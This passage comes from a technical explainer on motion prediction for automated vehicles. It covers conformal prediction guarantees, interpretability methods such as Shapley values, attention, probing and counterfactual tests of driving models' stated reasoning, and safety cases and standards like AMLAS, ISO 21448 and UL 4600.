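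Shu and colleagues also estimate how many seconds of each forecast a planner should use. At a target of 80%, the estimate is 3.9 seconds in normal driving, 1.1 at intersections and 0.8 in lane changes. At 95%, it is half a second or less everywhere. The statistical guarantee doesn't extend to these cut-offs, because they depend on a risk formula and a threshold that the researchers chose.

Separate calibration for each type of scene works only if the vehicle can identify the type before it makes a prediction. It can usually identify an intersection from the map, but it can't sort scenes by whether the car in the next lane is about to cut in, because that is what it has to predict.

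Marques and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on outcomes, which engineers know for recorded cases. Their monitor checks the vehicle's planned path rather than forecasting paths. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, receives a front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it and estimates whether following that path for 2.5 seconds will end in a collision. The researchers rank the errors for paths that ended in a collision separately from the rest. If the data are exchangeable, the monitor will flag at least 90% of unsafe paths, however rare they are. The researchers also "localise" the threshold by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current scene.

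They tested the monitor on 15,321 simulated camera frames with two vision-language models, Qwen and Cosmos:

| Version of the monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | Safe paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Localised, but one threshold for both outcomes | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds, not localised | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
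| Separate thresholds, localised | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

After calibration, a nearly useless detector catches almost nine in ten unsafe paths. But it also flags about half of the safe ones, so a vehicle that braked at every alarm would stop too often to be practical. Both the share of unsafe paths caught and the number of false alarms rise with each row of the table, so some of the improvement may come from a more sensitive threshold, which can be set without localisation.

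### When new errors don't resemble the old ones

The third row of that table also shows what happens when exchangeability fails. Separate thresholds should have caught 90% of unsafe paths, but they caught only 77.5% and 80.5%. Marques and colleagues had followed good practice by keeping the test scenarios out of the calibration data, so the monitor faced situations unlike those used to set its thresholds.

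The frames were also far from independent, since all 40,455 in the study came from 90 drives through 30 scenarios.

In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) deal with this dependence by treating a whole drive as one case. They keep only the largest error from each drive and rank the drives by it. The moments within a drive can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the drives themselves are exchangeable.

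Their error measure is also more relevant to safety. They measure how far the planner overestimated its clearance, the smallest gap between the vehicle and any other road user over the next 4 seconds. They then subtract the ranked error from every later estimate to get a lower bound on the true clearance.

Chang and Ahmed calibrate on the errors of the path that the planner selects, rather than the errors of all its candidates. A planner that picks the safest-looking of 15 paths will tend to pick one whose clearance it has overestimated, so a correction based on all candidates would be too small.

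The evaluation used 300 nuPlan drives, half for calibration and half for testing. The bound held in 93.3% to 96.7% of test drives, depending on how the planner estimated clearance, against a target of 90%. When the planner used a single forecast, the correction was 1.43 m, and only 69% of the selected paths still had a guaranteed clearance of zero or more. When it sampled many futures and averaged the worst 10%, the correction fell to 0.03 m and the share rose to 87%. Both guarantees are equally valid, but the second is much more useful to a vehicle in traffic.

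However, Chang and Ahmed evaluated only one moment per drive. The method is built for many dependent moments, but the experiment doesn't show how large the correction would need to be to cover all of them. The correction would probably grow, because it depends on the worst moment of each drive.

Treating each drive as a unit doesn't help if the vehicle moves to a different place. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately using the single forecast, the correction was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh, 0.66 m in Boston and 2.70 m in Singapore. Each figure is based on only 50 drives, and a few large errors explain the one for Singapore. Still, a company that calibrated in Pittsburgh and expanded to Singapore might start with a correction that is far too small. The corrections differed less between cities when they used sampled futures, ranging from 0.02 to 0.24 m.

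### When other road users react to the vehicle

The vehicle itself can also cause the shift. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who stops because a robot has come too close. The original planning method's guarantee holds only if the vehicle's movements don't affect how others move. Lindemann and colleagues consider this assumption approximately true of a car that drives conservatively.

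The assumption is harder to defend in dense traffic, where adding the regions may itself break it. If the regions make the vehicle leave wider gaps, other drivers may cut in more often than they did when engineers collected the errors. This is another example of the dynamics gap. The engineers can recalibrate, but the new radius will change the vehicle's behaviour again. Chang and Ahmed's main test could not reveal this problem because the other road users followed recordings and did not react to the vehicle.

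One remedy, which Lindemann and colleagues suggest for future planners, is to enlarge the regions until they are valid for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. It is difficult to choose that distance before seeing the shift.

Another is to adjust the regions while driving. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate *α* with a working value *α*ₜ, which changes after every forecast:

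*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the truth fell outside the region (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and *γ* is the step size. A miss lowers the working value, which makes the next region larger. With a target of 0.1 and the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, 0.005, each miss lowers the working value by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, so the working value settles only if about one forecast in ten is a miss.

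This works without exchangeability, whatever the other road users do. But the promise is weaker, because it concerns only the average over a long run. After T forecasts:

|average miss rate − *α*| ≤ (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*γ*T)

If the working value starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. Guaranteeing an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 18,100 forecasts, or about half an hour of driving at ten forecasts a second. For the first 18 seconds, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. A larger step size reduces the number of forecasts needed but makes the regions unstable. At *γ* = 0.05, three misses in a row push the working value from 0.1 to below zero, and the region becomes infinite.

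A method can also meet a long-run average and still be useless. If it drew a region the size of a city for nine of every ten forecasts and no region for the tenth, it would miss exactly 10% of the time. A method could also meet the average with most of its misses falling on cut-ins.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where it kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis while a fixed miss rate did not. Dixit and colleagues built the method into a planner for a drone that avoids a flying frisbee. The errors of the latest forecasts aren't known yet, so the planner updates each region using forecasts it made earlier. Their theorem covers only the forecast for the next time step.

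In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use fixed regions until a statistical test shows that recent errors differ too much from the calibration errors, and then switch to adaptive updating. Their system also requires less confidence for moments further in the future, so that the regions for those times don't block every path. In a simulation with three moving obstacles, their robot reached its goal, while a simpler planner collided.

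Lowering the confidence level keeps the robot moving but loses any guarantee for the whole plan. Under Liang and colleagues' theorem, the chance of a violation is at most the sum of the accepted miss rates at each step. If the average rate over 50 steps were 10% (an invented number), the sum would be 5, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The robot carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so the near-term regions matter most.

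### How far is 90% from what driving needs?

Cruise counted 123,560 left turns. If each had come with one 90% region for the oncoming car, the car would have been outside its region about 12,000 times. Most of these misses would have been harmless, because the car was further away than predicted or the planner corrected its path at the next forecast. But we can't tell from the guarantee how many would have been dangerous.

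Guarantees about distance are easier to interpret, but the failure rates are still far too high for a road vehicle. In Lindemann and colleagues' 100 simulated drives, which total 50 minutes, the car came too close to a pedestrian once. At a success rate of 95% per drive, this would happen about once every ten minutes.

Engineers can choose a smaller *α*, but this requires more calibration data. A miss rate of 0.001, the braking threshold in the side-road example, requires at least 999 calibration errors for a single moment, or at least 19,999 if engineers split the rate evenly over 20 steps.

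A conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the minimum of 999 prediction errors for a miss rate of 0.001 may not be enough in a particular case. With 999 errors, the radius is the largest of them, and the chance that the true miss rate is above 0.001 is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. To reduce that chance to 5%, engineers need 2,995 errors. They would need the same number of observations to show directly that an event is rarer than one in a thousand, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the need for evidence about rare events.

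The regions also grow as the target coverage rises. At intersections, the average area that Shu and colleagues report is 303 m² at a target of 80%, 691 m² at 90% and 1,313 m² at 95%, so it roughly doubles each time the miss rate halves. The growth would stop well before the area reached the 65,000 m² or so that this trend implies for a miss rate of 0.001, because a car can only turn, brake and accelerate so hard. For very small miss rates, engineers may do better to start from those physical limits, which don't depend on how many unusual manoeuvres the calibration data contain.

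## Can people see why a predictor made its forecast?

A conformal region limits how often a forecast misses, but it doesn't show why the predictor made that forecast. If a car ends up outside its region, an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat has to find out what caused the error. An investigator needs to know the same thing after a crash.

Interpretability can mean making a predictor's output readable or explaining how the model produced it. Suppose a screen in the Zoox robotaxi had shown "95% pulls out, 5% stops" (invented numbers) next to the car in the driveway. Anyone could have read that forecast, but they couldn't have told from it whether the 95% came from the car's speed, the layout of the driveway or a coincidence in the training data.

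### Grouping paths by intention

A forecast with twelve endpoints for one car is hard to read, especially when most lie in the same lane and differ only in how far the car travels. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues therefore added a layer to DenseTNT that groups the endpoints by intention, such as staying in lane or changing lanes.

The layer does the sorting with the map. For each endpoint, it finds lanes whose centreline passes within 2.5 m and that run in roughly the direction the car would be heading. Endpoints in lanes that don't merge go into different groups. An endpoint between two lanes can belong partly to both, with a larger share for the lane that is closer and better aligned. The layer then calculates a probability *γ*ₖ for each group *k*:

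*p*ₖ = Σₙ *s*ₙ · *α*ₙₖ

*γ*ₖ = exp(*p*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*p*ⱼ)

Here *s*ₙ is DenseTNT's score for endpoint *n*, and *α*ₙₖ is the share of that endpoint belonging to group *k*. The display shows each group as a circle coloured by its probability, with a shaded ellipse for the uncertainty about how far the car will travel.

The grouped display is much easier to read, but parts of it come from the layer rather than the predictor. If the scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, the formula can't give the likelier of two groups more than e/(e + 1), or about 73%. A car almost certain to go straight would then appear to have about a 27% chance of turning. If a group has only one endpoint, the layer draws its ellipse from fixed values the researchers chose. The layer also removes DenseTNT's wrong-way paths. This may help a planner, but an engineer who looked only at the grouped display would not learn that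 the predictor produces them.

The layer had little effect on the endpoint error, which includes a penalty for low confidence and went from 3.03 to 3.07. The equivalent score for the whole path improved from 2.71 to 1.67. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues attribute this improvement to having fewer groups, which gives the correct group a higher probability.

### What the experts' ratings measured

The same researchers asked 39 technical experts to compare ways of displaying forecasts. For each pair of displays, the experts chose the one they found easier to interpret, rated both on a five-point scale and explained their choice. Thirty-four (87.2%) found the intentions easier to understand than the separate paths, and the other five found them more confusing.

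| Displays compared | Mean ratings | *p*-value reported |
|---|---|---|
| One path / several paths (PGP) | 3.41 / 4.18 | below 0.001 |
| One path / twelve paths (DenseTNT) | 3.28 / 3.59 | 0.19 |
| Three paths / ten paths | 3.82 / 3.64 | 0.41 |
| 2 seconds ahead / 6 seconds ahead | 2.87 / 4.33 | below 0.001 |
| Separate paths / intentions | 3.21 / 4.10 | below 0.001 |

The researchers used Welch's test, which assumes that two different groups of people gave the ratings, but every expert rated both displays, so they should have used a paired test. For intentions, the mistake doesn't change the conclusion. Even if the experts who rated one display highest had always rated the other lowest, the published means and variances would give a *p*-value of about 0.001 in a paired test. The mistake matters more where the survey found no clear difference. If the two ratings for DenseTNT's single path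 and twelve paths had a correlation of 0.7, for example, a paired test would give a *p*-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.19.

It is also unclear what the experts liked about the intentions, because the intentions were shown with probabilities and the separate paths were not. Several experts commented that probabilities were valuable, and people complained that DenseTNT's twelve paths lacked them. Adding probabilities to the original paths might have achieved part of the improvement.

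More importantly, the ratings measure how well the experts felt they understood the forecast, and nobody asked them to pick out wrong forecasts. People can easily feel they understand a forecast without being able to tell whether it is wrong, as the preference for longer forecasts suggests. The experts rated a 6-second forecast far above a 2-second one because it gave them more information about the scene, although errors usually grow with time. A tidy display of a bad forecast might also get high ratings. To test whether a display helps people judge a predictor, researchers would have to show people both good and bad forecasts and count how often they can tell them apart.

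### Which inputs reduced the error?

Attribution methods are meant to explain a forecast by dividing the credit for it among the inputs. One of the most common methods uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It removes inputs in every possible combination and averages how much difference each input makes.

Suppose a predictor's error is 10 m with no useful input, 3 m with only the car's own past movement, 8 m with only its neighbours, and 2 m with both (invented numbers). Adding the past movement cuts the error by 7 m if it is added first and by 6 m if it is added after the neighbours, so its Shapley value is the average, 6.5 m. Adding the neighbours cuts the error by 2 m if they are added first and by 1 m if they are added second, so their Shapley value is 1.5 m. The two values add up to the total improvement of 8 m.

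Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied this method in *You Mostly Walk Alone* to predictors that, according to their designers, performed well partly because they modelled how road users affect each other. To remove a neighbour, they cut its connection to the road user being predicted. To remove past movement, they replaced it with that of someone standing still. They then recorded the contribution of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged these contributions over the dataset.

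On nuScenes and two collections of mostly pedestrian movement, neighbouring road users contributed almost nothing. A random road user copied in from elsewhere contributed about as much as the real neighbours. For Trajectron++ on nuScenes, the average displacement error was 0.49 with or without the neighbours.

The researchers then trained the same designs on recordings of professional basketball, where players constantly react to each other. Without data on the other players and the ball, Trajectron++'s average error rose by 36% and its endpoint error by 69%. The design could therefore learn interactions, but learning them would have done little to reduce its error on the traffic data.

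This result is useful because it contradicts what the predictors' designers believed about them and suggests a remedy, which is training data with more interaction. But a low Shapley value can also mean that the neighbours had no influence on the outcome, as Makansi and colleagues point out, so it indicates a fault only if engineers know that the neighbours did have an influence. The traffic result is also an average, so it could hide neighbours that helped in some scenes and hurt in others, as in the deletion tests by Roelofs and colleagues.

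Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, used a similar method on their own predictor and got nearly the opposite ranking. On Waymo's data, the map contributed most, followed by traffic signals and then neighbours, while the road user's own past movement contributed least. Attribution did not reduce accuracy, because it analyses a finished model. The model's average error on the test set was 0.85 m, compared with 0.86 m for a close competitor.

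The models and datasets differ, so both rankings may be right. Liu and colleagues' interpretation of their ranking is more doubtful. They take it as a sign that the model has learned correctly, because it agrees with how people drive, and they say past movement ranks low because the map makes it redundant. But if past movement had ranked first, that would have seemed just as natural, since a car's speed and heading are the obvious guide to where it will be in a second. An explanation that matches human expectations is plausible, but a separate test is needed to show whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the output.

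### Do attention weights explain the forecast?

Many predictors contain attention weights, numbers that set how strongly each element of the scene feeds into the next step of the calculation. These weights do not necessarily show what mattered to the forecast, though they can look like an explanation when an engineer draws them, for example as a thick line from a car to the pedestrian with the highest weight.

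Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, rebuilt PGP to make such pictures possible. Their version represents the scene as a graph whose points are vehicles, pedestrians and lane segments, with lines connecting those that may affect each other. It was as accurate as the original, with a best-of-five average error of 1.27 m against 1.28 m. The researchers compared its attention weights with the results of GNNExplainer, a separate method that searches for the smallest set of connections that preserves the forecast.

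The two methods mostly highlighted the same road users. To test faithfulness, the researchers deleted connections and checked whether the forecast changed:

| Method | Connections marked unimportant | Forecasts changed after deleting the important ones | Forecasts changed after deleting the unimportant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 64% | 57% | 96% |
| GNNExplainer | 81% | 47% | 97% |

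If the explanations were faithful, the last column would be close to zero, because removing unimportant connections shouldn't change the forecast. Instead, the forecast nearly always changed. Part of the reason is that far more connections were marked unimportant than important, so this test removed much more of the scene. The score also measures only whether a forecast changed, not by how much. Deleting the same number of connections at random would have been a fairer comparison. Still, these results give little reason to believe that the thick lines show what the forecast depended on.

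The pictures did show that the model gave high weights to pedestrians and vehicles that took no part in the manoeuvre and only marked the edge of the road. The researchers suspected that this happened because their map contained only lane centrelines. Roelofs and colleagues also suspected that their models used other vehicles to locate the road.

Another test in the graph study, called a counterfactual, was easier to interpret. The researchers changed a scene and compared the new forecast with the old one. When they put a stopped vehicle in front of a car that was about to go straight, most of the ten predicted paths turned right instead, and two improbable ones left the road. This shows directly that the forecast depends on the vehicle ahead. But they presented only a handful of selected scenes, so the test doesn't show how often the predictor responds sensibly.

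### Reading and steering a network's internal values

Engineers can also examine the numbers a network computes as it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a car is moving fast, from those numbers. If it succeeds, the network represents the property in a form that is easy to extract.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) trained probes on three predictors, including Wayformer and RedMotion. For RedMotion trained on Waymo's data, a probe identified the speed class (high, moderate, low or backwards) correctly 94.5% of the time. This is not surprising, since speed is one of the model's inputs, and it doesn't show that the forecast depends on the internal values the probe uses.

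They therefore also changed the predictor's internal values. They collected these values for slow and fast vehicles, calculated the main direction in which the two sets differ, and added a multiple of that direction while the predictor was running. The forecast speeds rose and fell almost in proportion to the multiple. An adjustment of −50 lowered the predicted speed by about 50%, and the modified paths still fitted the road in the examples they show. This is stronger evidence than the probe because changing the internal values changed the forecast.

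The technique could also correct the predictor's forecasts without changing the predictor itself. Taş and Wagner simulated slow traffic by halving the future speeds in Waymo's recordings. The unmodified predictor's average error was 3.27 m, and an adjustment of −50 reduced it to 1.17 m. The share of misses fell from 58% to 24%. The researchers knew they had halved the speeds, but on a real road someone would first have to notice that traffic was behaving differently and work out by how much.

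The directions are also less specific than their labels suggest. The "speed" direction and the direction from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" are only 11 degrees apart, so an engineer who adjusted the "vehicle" control would mostly be adjusting speed. Some overlap makes sense because vehicles are faster than pedestrians.

The method worked much less well when Taş and Wagner trained RedMotion on the Argoverse 2 dataset, with the same lengths of past and future movement. The probe's accuracy for speed fell to 75.3%, and a straight-line relationship between adjustment and speed accounted for only 28% of the variation, compared with 97% for the Waymo model. An engineer would have to check each trained network separately before using its controls.

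### Predictors built from readable parts

Engineers can design a network with an intermediate output that people can read, instead of explaining a finished network. Vivekanandan and colleagues gave their predictor a "motion bank" of 4,096 paths taken from the training data. For each road user, the predictor selects six paths from the bank, and a second network adjusts them to the scene. Before the adjustment, an engineer can check whether the six paths include, for instance, the left turn the driver later made.

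The readable stage reduced distance accuracy only slightly. On Argoverse 2, the best of six paths ended 1.33 m from the true endpoint on average, better than MTR's 1.44 m but worse than DeMo's 1.17 m. On Waymo's data, the average error was 0.55 m, compared with 0.60 m for MTR. The probabilities were clearly worse than MTR's. Mean average precision, which penalises confident misses, was 0.29 for the same version and 0.34 for a larger one, compared with 0.42 for MTR. Vivekanandan and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to poorly calibrated confidence, which a planner relies on when deciding whether to brake at the side road.

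The readable stage also covers only part of the calculation. The paper concludes that the design removes the "black box", but its introduction refers to a "black-box decoding phase" after the paths have been selected. A person can see which paths went into the second network, but not why it changed them. The attention weights are also easy to overread, as in the graph study. At the selection stage, about 42% of the attention goes to neighbours and less than 8% to the road user's own past, and the researchers conclude that the model infers its initial paths mainly from the neighbours. But the second network receives the road user's past again, so the final forecast could depend heavily on that past.

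Kohaut and colleagues used traffic rules as the readable part. In their system, TraCS, a language model translates written rules into a logic program, which scores how well each of six predicted paths complies. The system then combines the scores with the original predictor's probabilities:

new probability ∝ original probability × (rule score)^*w*

For each scene, a small neural network sets the weight *w* to 1 or 0, so the rules either count fully or not at all.

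The choice is essential because people break rules. The driver in San Francisco, for example, sped straight on from a right-turn lane. If a predictor had given turning right and going straight 50% each, and their rule scores were 0.9 and 0.1 (invented numbers), then with *w* = 1 the lawful turn would get 90% and the path the driver took only 10%. In the tests, applying the rules in every scene made all three predictors less accurate. When the network chose, the error of the most probable path, including a penalty for low confidence, fell by 0.2% to 0.3%.

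That average gain is tiny, but in the tenth of scenes where the original predictor was worst, the gain was 9 to 19 times the average. In one example, a bus drove straight through a junction, and the rules moved the correct path from the lowest probability to the highest. A network that was always right about when to apply the rules would have improved the average 9 to 21 times as much. Engineers can read the rules and correct a bad one, but a neural network still decides when they apply.

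### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and output words and actions, write out a reason before they choose a path. They plan the vehicle's own path, but the reason often includes a claim about another road user, such as that a pedestrian is about to cross. A written reason is the most natural form of explanation for a passenger or an investigator.

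NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that generates a short "chain of causation" linking its decision to the events that justify it. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve the text and make the planned path agree with it. After this training, reasoning quality, as scored by another AI model, improved by 45%, and consistency between reasoning and action rose by 37%.

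A stated reason can be consistent with an action without having produced it. A driver might brake out of habit, then notice a pedestrian and give that as the reason. The same can happen in Alpamayo. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the component that produces the path uses the images and the vehicle's past motion as well as the written reason, so it could work largely without the text.

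Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this possibility by training models with different information removed. They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes from nuPlan, each with camera images, a text description of the vehicle's own state, history and route, and a written chain of reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, but removing the vehicle's state, history and route lowered them sharply. A model trained without images or reasoning planned at least as well as the complete version.

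Reinforcement learning did not substantially restore the link. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the models mostly extend the vehicle's past motion. The reasoning examples used for training may have contributed to this. To produce them, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, a language model, the path a human driver had taken and asked it to explain the logic behind it. Models trained on such texts learn to imitate explanations written after the outcome was known.

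However, these experiments compare models trained differently. They show that a model can plan well without writing a reason, but a model that does write one might still use it to plan.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reason a model writes affects the path it produces. The researchers let each of four finished models write its reason, changed the text, and had the model produce a path from the altered version, keeping everything else the same. For example, "nudge left" because of a truck on the right might become "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. In other versions, they negated the decision, used one from another scene, or replaced the text with meaningless characters.

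Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they also measured how far the path moved when they rephrased the reason without changing its meaning. The effect of meaning is then:

effect = change in path after altering the meaning − change in path after rephrasing

The effects were small compared with those of blanking out the cameras, across different designs and benchmarks, but almost any edit would look small beside that. A small effect may also be good for safety. If the cameras show a clear road and someone inserts a false sentence about a pedestrian, the vehicle arguably shouldn't stop. But the sentence can't be the reason for the path if the path hardly depends on it.

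The text might still be an accurate report if the same pedestrian in the images led to both the sentence and the braking. To test this, Manalu and colleagues edited the images in 425 cases, removing the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. If a truck caused the vehicle to move over, removing the truck should change both the stated reason and the path. If only the stated reason changes, the truck influenced the text but not the driving. From both sets of tests, they conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

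The four models included Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 version they tested had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so their result for that model doesn't contradict NVIDIA's 37% improvement. Alpamayo-1.5 had been trained that way and was part of the same overall pattern. Training for consistency may therefore make words and actions match more often without making the action depend on the words.

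### Have explanations helped engineers find faults?

The best argument for interpretability is that it can expose a systematic fault without crashes or thousands of test cases. Uber's software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Anyone who read that rule would have known immediately which situations the software would handle badly. If engineers could read a learned predictor as easily, they could correct many weaknesses before release.

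Readable records also help after a crash. In Tempe, the NTSB used the stored labels and predicted paths to trace the wrong forecasts to the software's design, which made it possible to hold the company to account. If an end-to-end system stored only camera images, a path and a one-sentence explanation, the explanation would be the easiest evidence to use. But an explanation such as "keep speed because the lane is clear" could mislead investigators if it had no influence on the path. An unfaithful explanation may be worse than none, because people stop looking once they have an answer.

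A faithful explanation can reveal a flaw in a predictor, but it doesn't show how often the predictor fails or whether its probabilities are right. Suppose an engineer knows for certain that the side-road predictor expects the waiting car to stay because it is stationary and has to give way. That reason is sensible, but it fits a 0.0005 chance of the car pulling out as well as a 0.03 chance, and the vehicle should continue in the first case and brake in the second.

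None of the studies of attribution, attention or internal values described here reports that the method found a fault in a deployed vehicle. Makansi and colleagues came closest when they found that well-known predictors ignored neighbours, but those were research models tested on public datasets. The finding also didn't strictly require Shapley values, since deleting all the neighbours at once gave the same result. Zoox credited "simulation and analysis" with locating its fault after the Las Vegas crash and didn't mention an explanation method. Companies publish so little about how they debug their software that such cases may exist without being reported.

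For engineers, the more dependable of these tools change something and measure the result. The change can be deleting a neighbour, adding a stopped car, shifting an internal value or rewriting a stated reason. These tests take more work than plotting attention weights or displaying a written reason, but they can show that an engineer's explanation is wrong.

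## How do engineers argue for safety when some predictions will be wrong?

Engineers can fix the faults they find in testing, but they can't remove every error, because no model can predict with certainty whether a waiting driver will pull out. Anyone who wants to put an automated vehicle on the road therefore has to argue that it will be safe enough even though some of its predictions will be wrong.

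### A safety case for a predictor

Engineers make this argument in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component.

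Under AMLAS, engineers first consider the whole vehicle to work out how a wrong model output could contribute to a hazard and what the model must achieve. They turn this into measurable requirements, specify the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in development, and test it again inside the vehicle. After a bad result at any stage, they may return to an earlier one.

For example (with invented numbers), suppose a company accepts at most one collision per million encounters with a car waiting at a side road. The car pulls out in 3% of encounters, or 30,000 times per million. If the predictor identifies 99% of these pull-outs in time for the planner to respond, 300 remain. If each of those would otherwise end in a collision, a separate emergency braking system has to prevent at least 299 collisions for the company to meet its limit.

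A short version of the predictor's part might look like this:

| Part of the case | What the engineers write | A possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The predictor warns the planner in time for at least 99% of pull-outs | A predictor that always warns would pass |
| Assumptions | Roads up to 50 km/h, no snow, a clear view of the side road | A parked van hides the waiting car |
| Data evidence | Recordings from the same sensors by day, at night and in rain, with many pull-outs | Few recordings of car park exits |
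| Test evidence | No missed warning in 299 pull-outs that the developers had never used | Most of the 299 come from a few easy junctions |
| Monitoring in use | The fleet logs every pull-out that came without a warning | The log records the error after it has happened |

The 299 comes from the same calculation as the 3,000 cases for the braking threshold, but with a limit of 1%. If cars pull out in 3% of encounters, collecting 299 pull-outs takes about 10,000 encounters.

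The claim is about warnings rather than average distance because AMLAS calls for requirements tied to the hazard, not generic performance scores. For example, Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30. The claim also needs a limit on false warnings, because otherwise the vehicle could satisfy the claim by braking at every side road.

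AMLAS requires engineers to consider whether the data is relevant to the place of use, complete across its conditions, accurate and balanced. A dataset like Argoverse, where nine in ten manoeuvres go straight ahead, would probably not be balanced enough to support a safety claim about turns.

### When the backup fails too

AMLAS also requires the vehicle to stay acceptably safe when the model makes the errors engineers expect. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of camera frames. The vehicle uses the majority result from several frames, so one wrong frame alone doesn't change the outcome. If errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time.

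But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. If the detector fails because a pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, it may well fail in all five frames, and the majority will be wrong too. Similarly, if the emergency brake in the side-road example uses the same cameras as the predictor, a parked van could block both systems' view, and the brake would then prevent fewer than 299 of the 300 collisions.

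A fallback that works in principle can also be unavailable where the vehicle needs it. For example, a vehicle can't pull onto the shoulder if the shoulder is blocked. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish the fallback specified in a design from the one a vehicle can achieve in a given scene. They propose that companies report each fallback's success rate for each type of condition, with a confidence interval.

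Monitoring has a similar limit. Ullrich and colleagues point out that developers can update a model after they discover a new situation, but the vehicle still has to handle that situation the first time it occurs.

### How much a safety case proves

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, especially classifiers. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the method, uses an object detector as its driving example. Engineers can mark a detector's output right or wrong for each image, but they can only check a forecast such as "30% left, 70% straight on" over many similar cases, because one car's path can't show whether the probabilities were right.

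A safety case for the predictor also leaves out the rest of the vehicle. York's researchers have since published SACE, a companion method for the whole vehicle that sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

A safety case is useful mainly because it makes assumptions visible. Uber's assumption about crosswalks in Tempe would have been easy to challenge if it had been written down. But the company that wants to release the vehicle usually writes the case, and a neat argument can rest on weak evidence. Outsiders have had few ways to check the case. In *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, a report on a 2022 European Commission workshop, Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023) wrote that there was still no scientifically sound method for auditing the decisions of learned driving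 systems.

### What the standards cover

Car makers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a predictor can be wrong without any malfunction. Four newer documents deal with parts of this problem.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Shinde and colleagues include limits in perception and decision-making among these inadequacies, and a wrong forecast fits the same description. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety requirements, data, the safety argument and monitoring after release for AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600 provides a framework for the safety case of an entire autonomous product, including its fallbacks. IEEE 2846 concerns the assumptions a driving system makes about what other road users may reasonably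 do.

The towed pickup that two Waymo cars struck in Phoenix shows how the four documents differ. Under ISO 21448, engineers would look for situations, such as unusual tows, that could cause wrong forecasts even when the predictor has not malfunctioned. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they would check whether the training and test data included such tows. Under UL 4600, they would have to explain in the safety case why the vehicle stays safe even if the forecast is wrong. IEEE 2846 is relevant to how far sideways the planner should assume a towed vehicle might swing.

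Shinde and colleagues describe UL 4600 as non-prescriptive, so a company can't satisfy it by reaching a set score on a benchmark. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

### Relying less on the forecast

Engineers can reduce the harm from a bad forecast instead of proving that the forecast is good. One way is to calculate a reachable set, which contains every position that another road user could physically reach by a given time. The calculation requires limits on the road user's speed, acceleration and steering but, unlike a conformal region, no record of past errors. If the vehicle's path stays clear of the set, the vehicle and the road user can't collide as long as those limits hold.

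Reachable sets grow quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². It will travel between 11 and 16.5 m in the first second, and between 14 and 58.5 m in the first three seconds. Pedestrians pose an even greater problem, because someone standing a metre from the lane could be in it within half a second at a brisk pace. A vehicle that avoided every reachable position would therefore have to crawl past every pavement with people on it.

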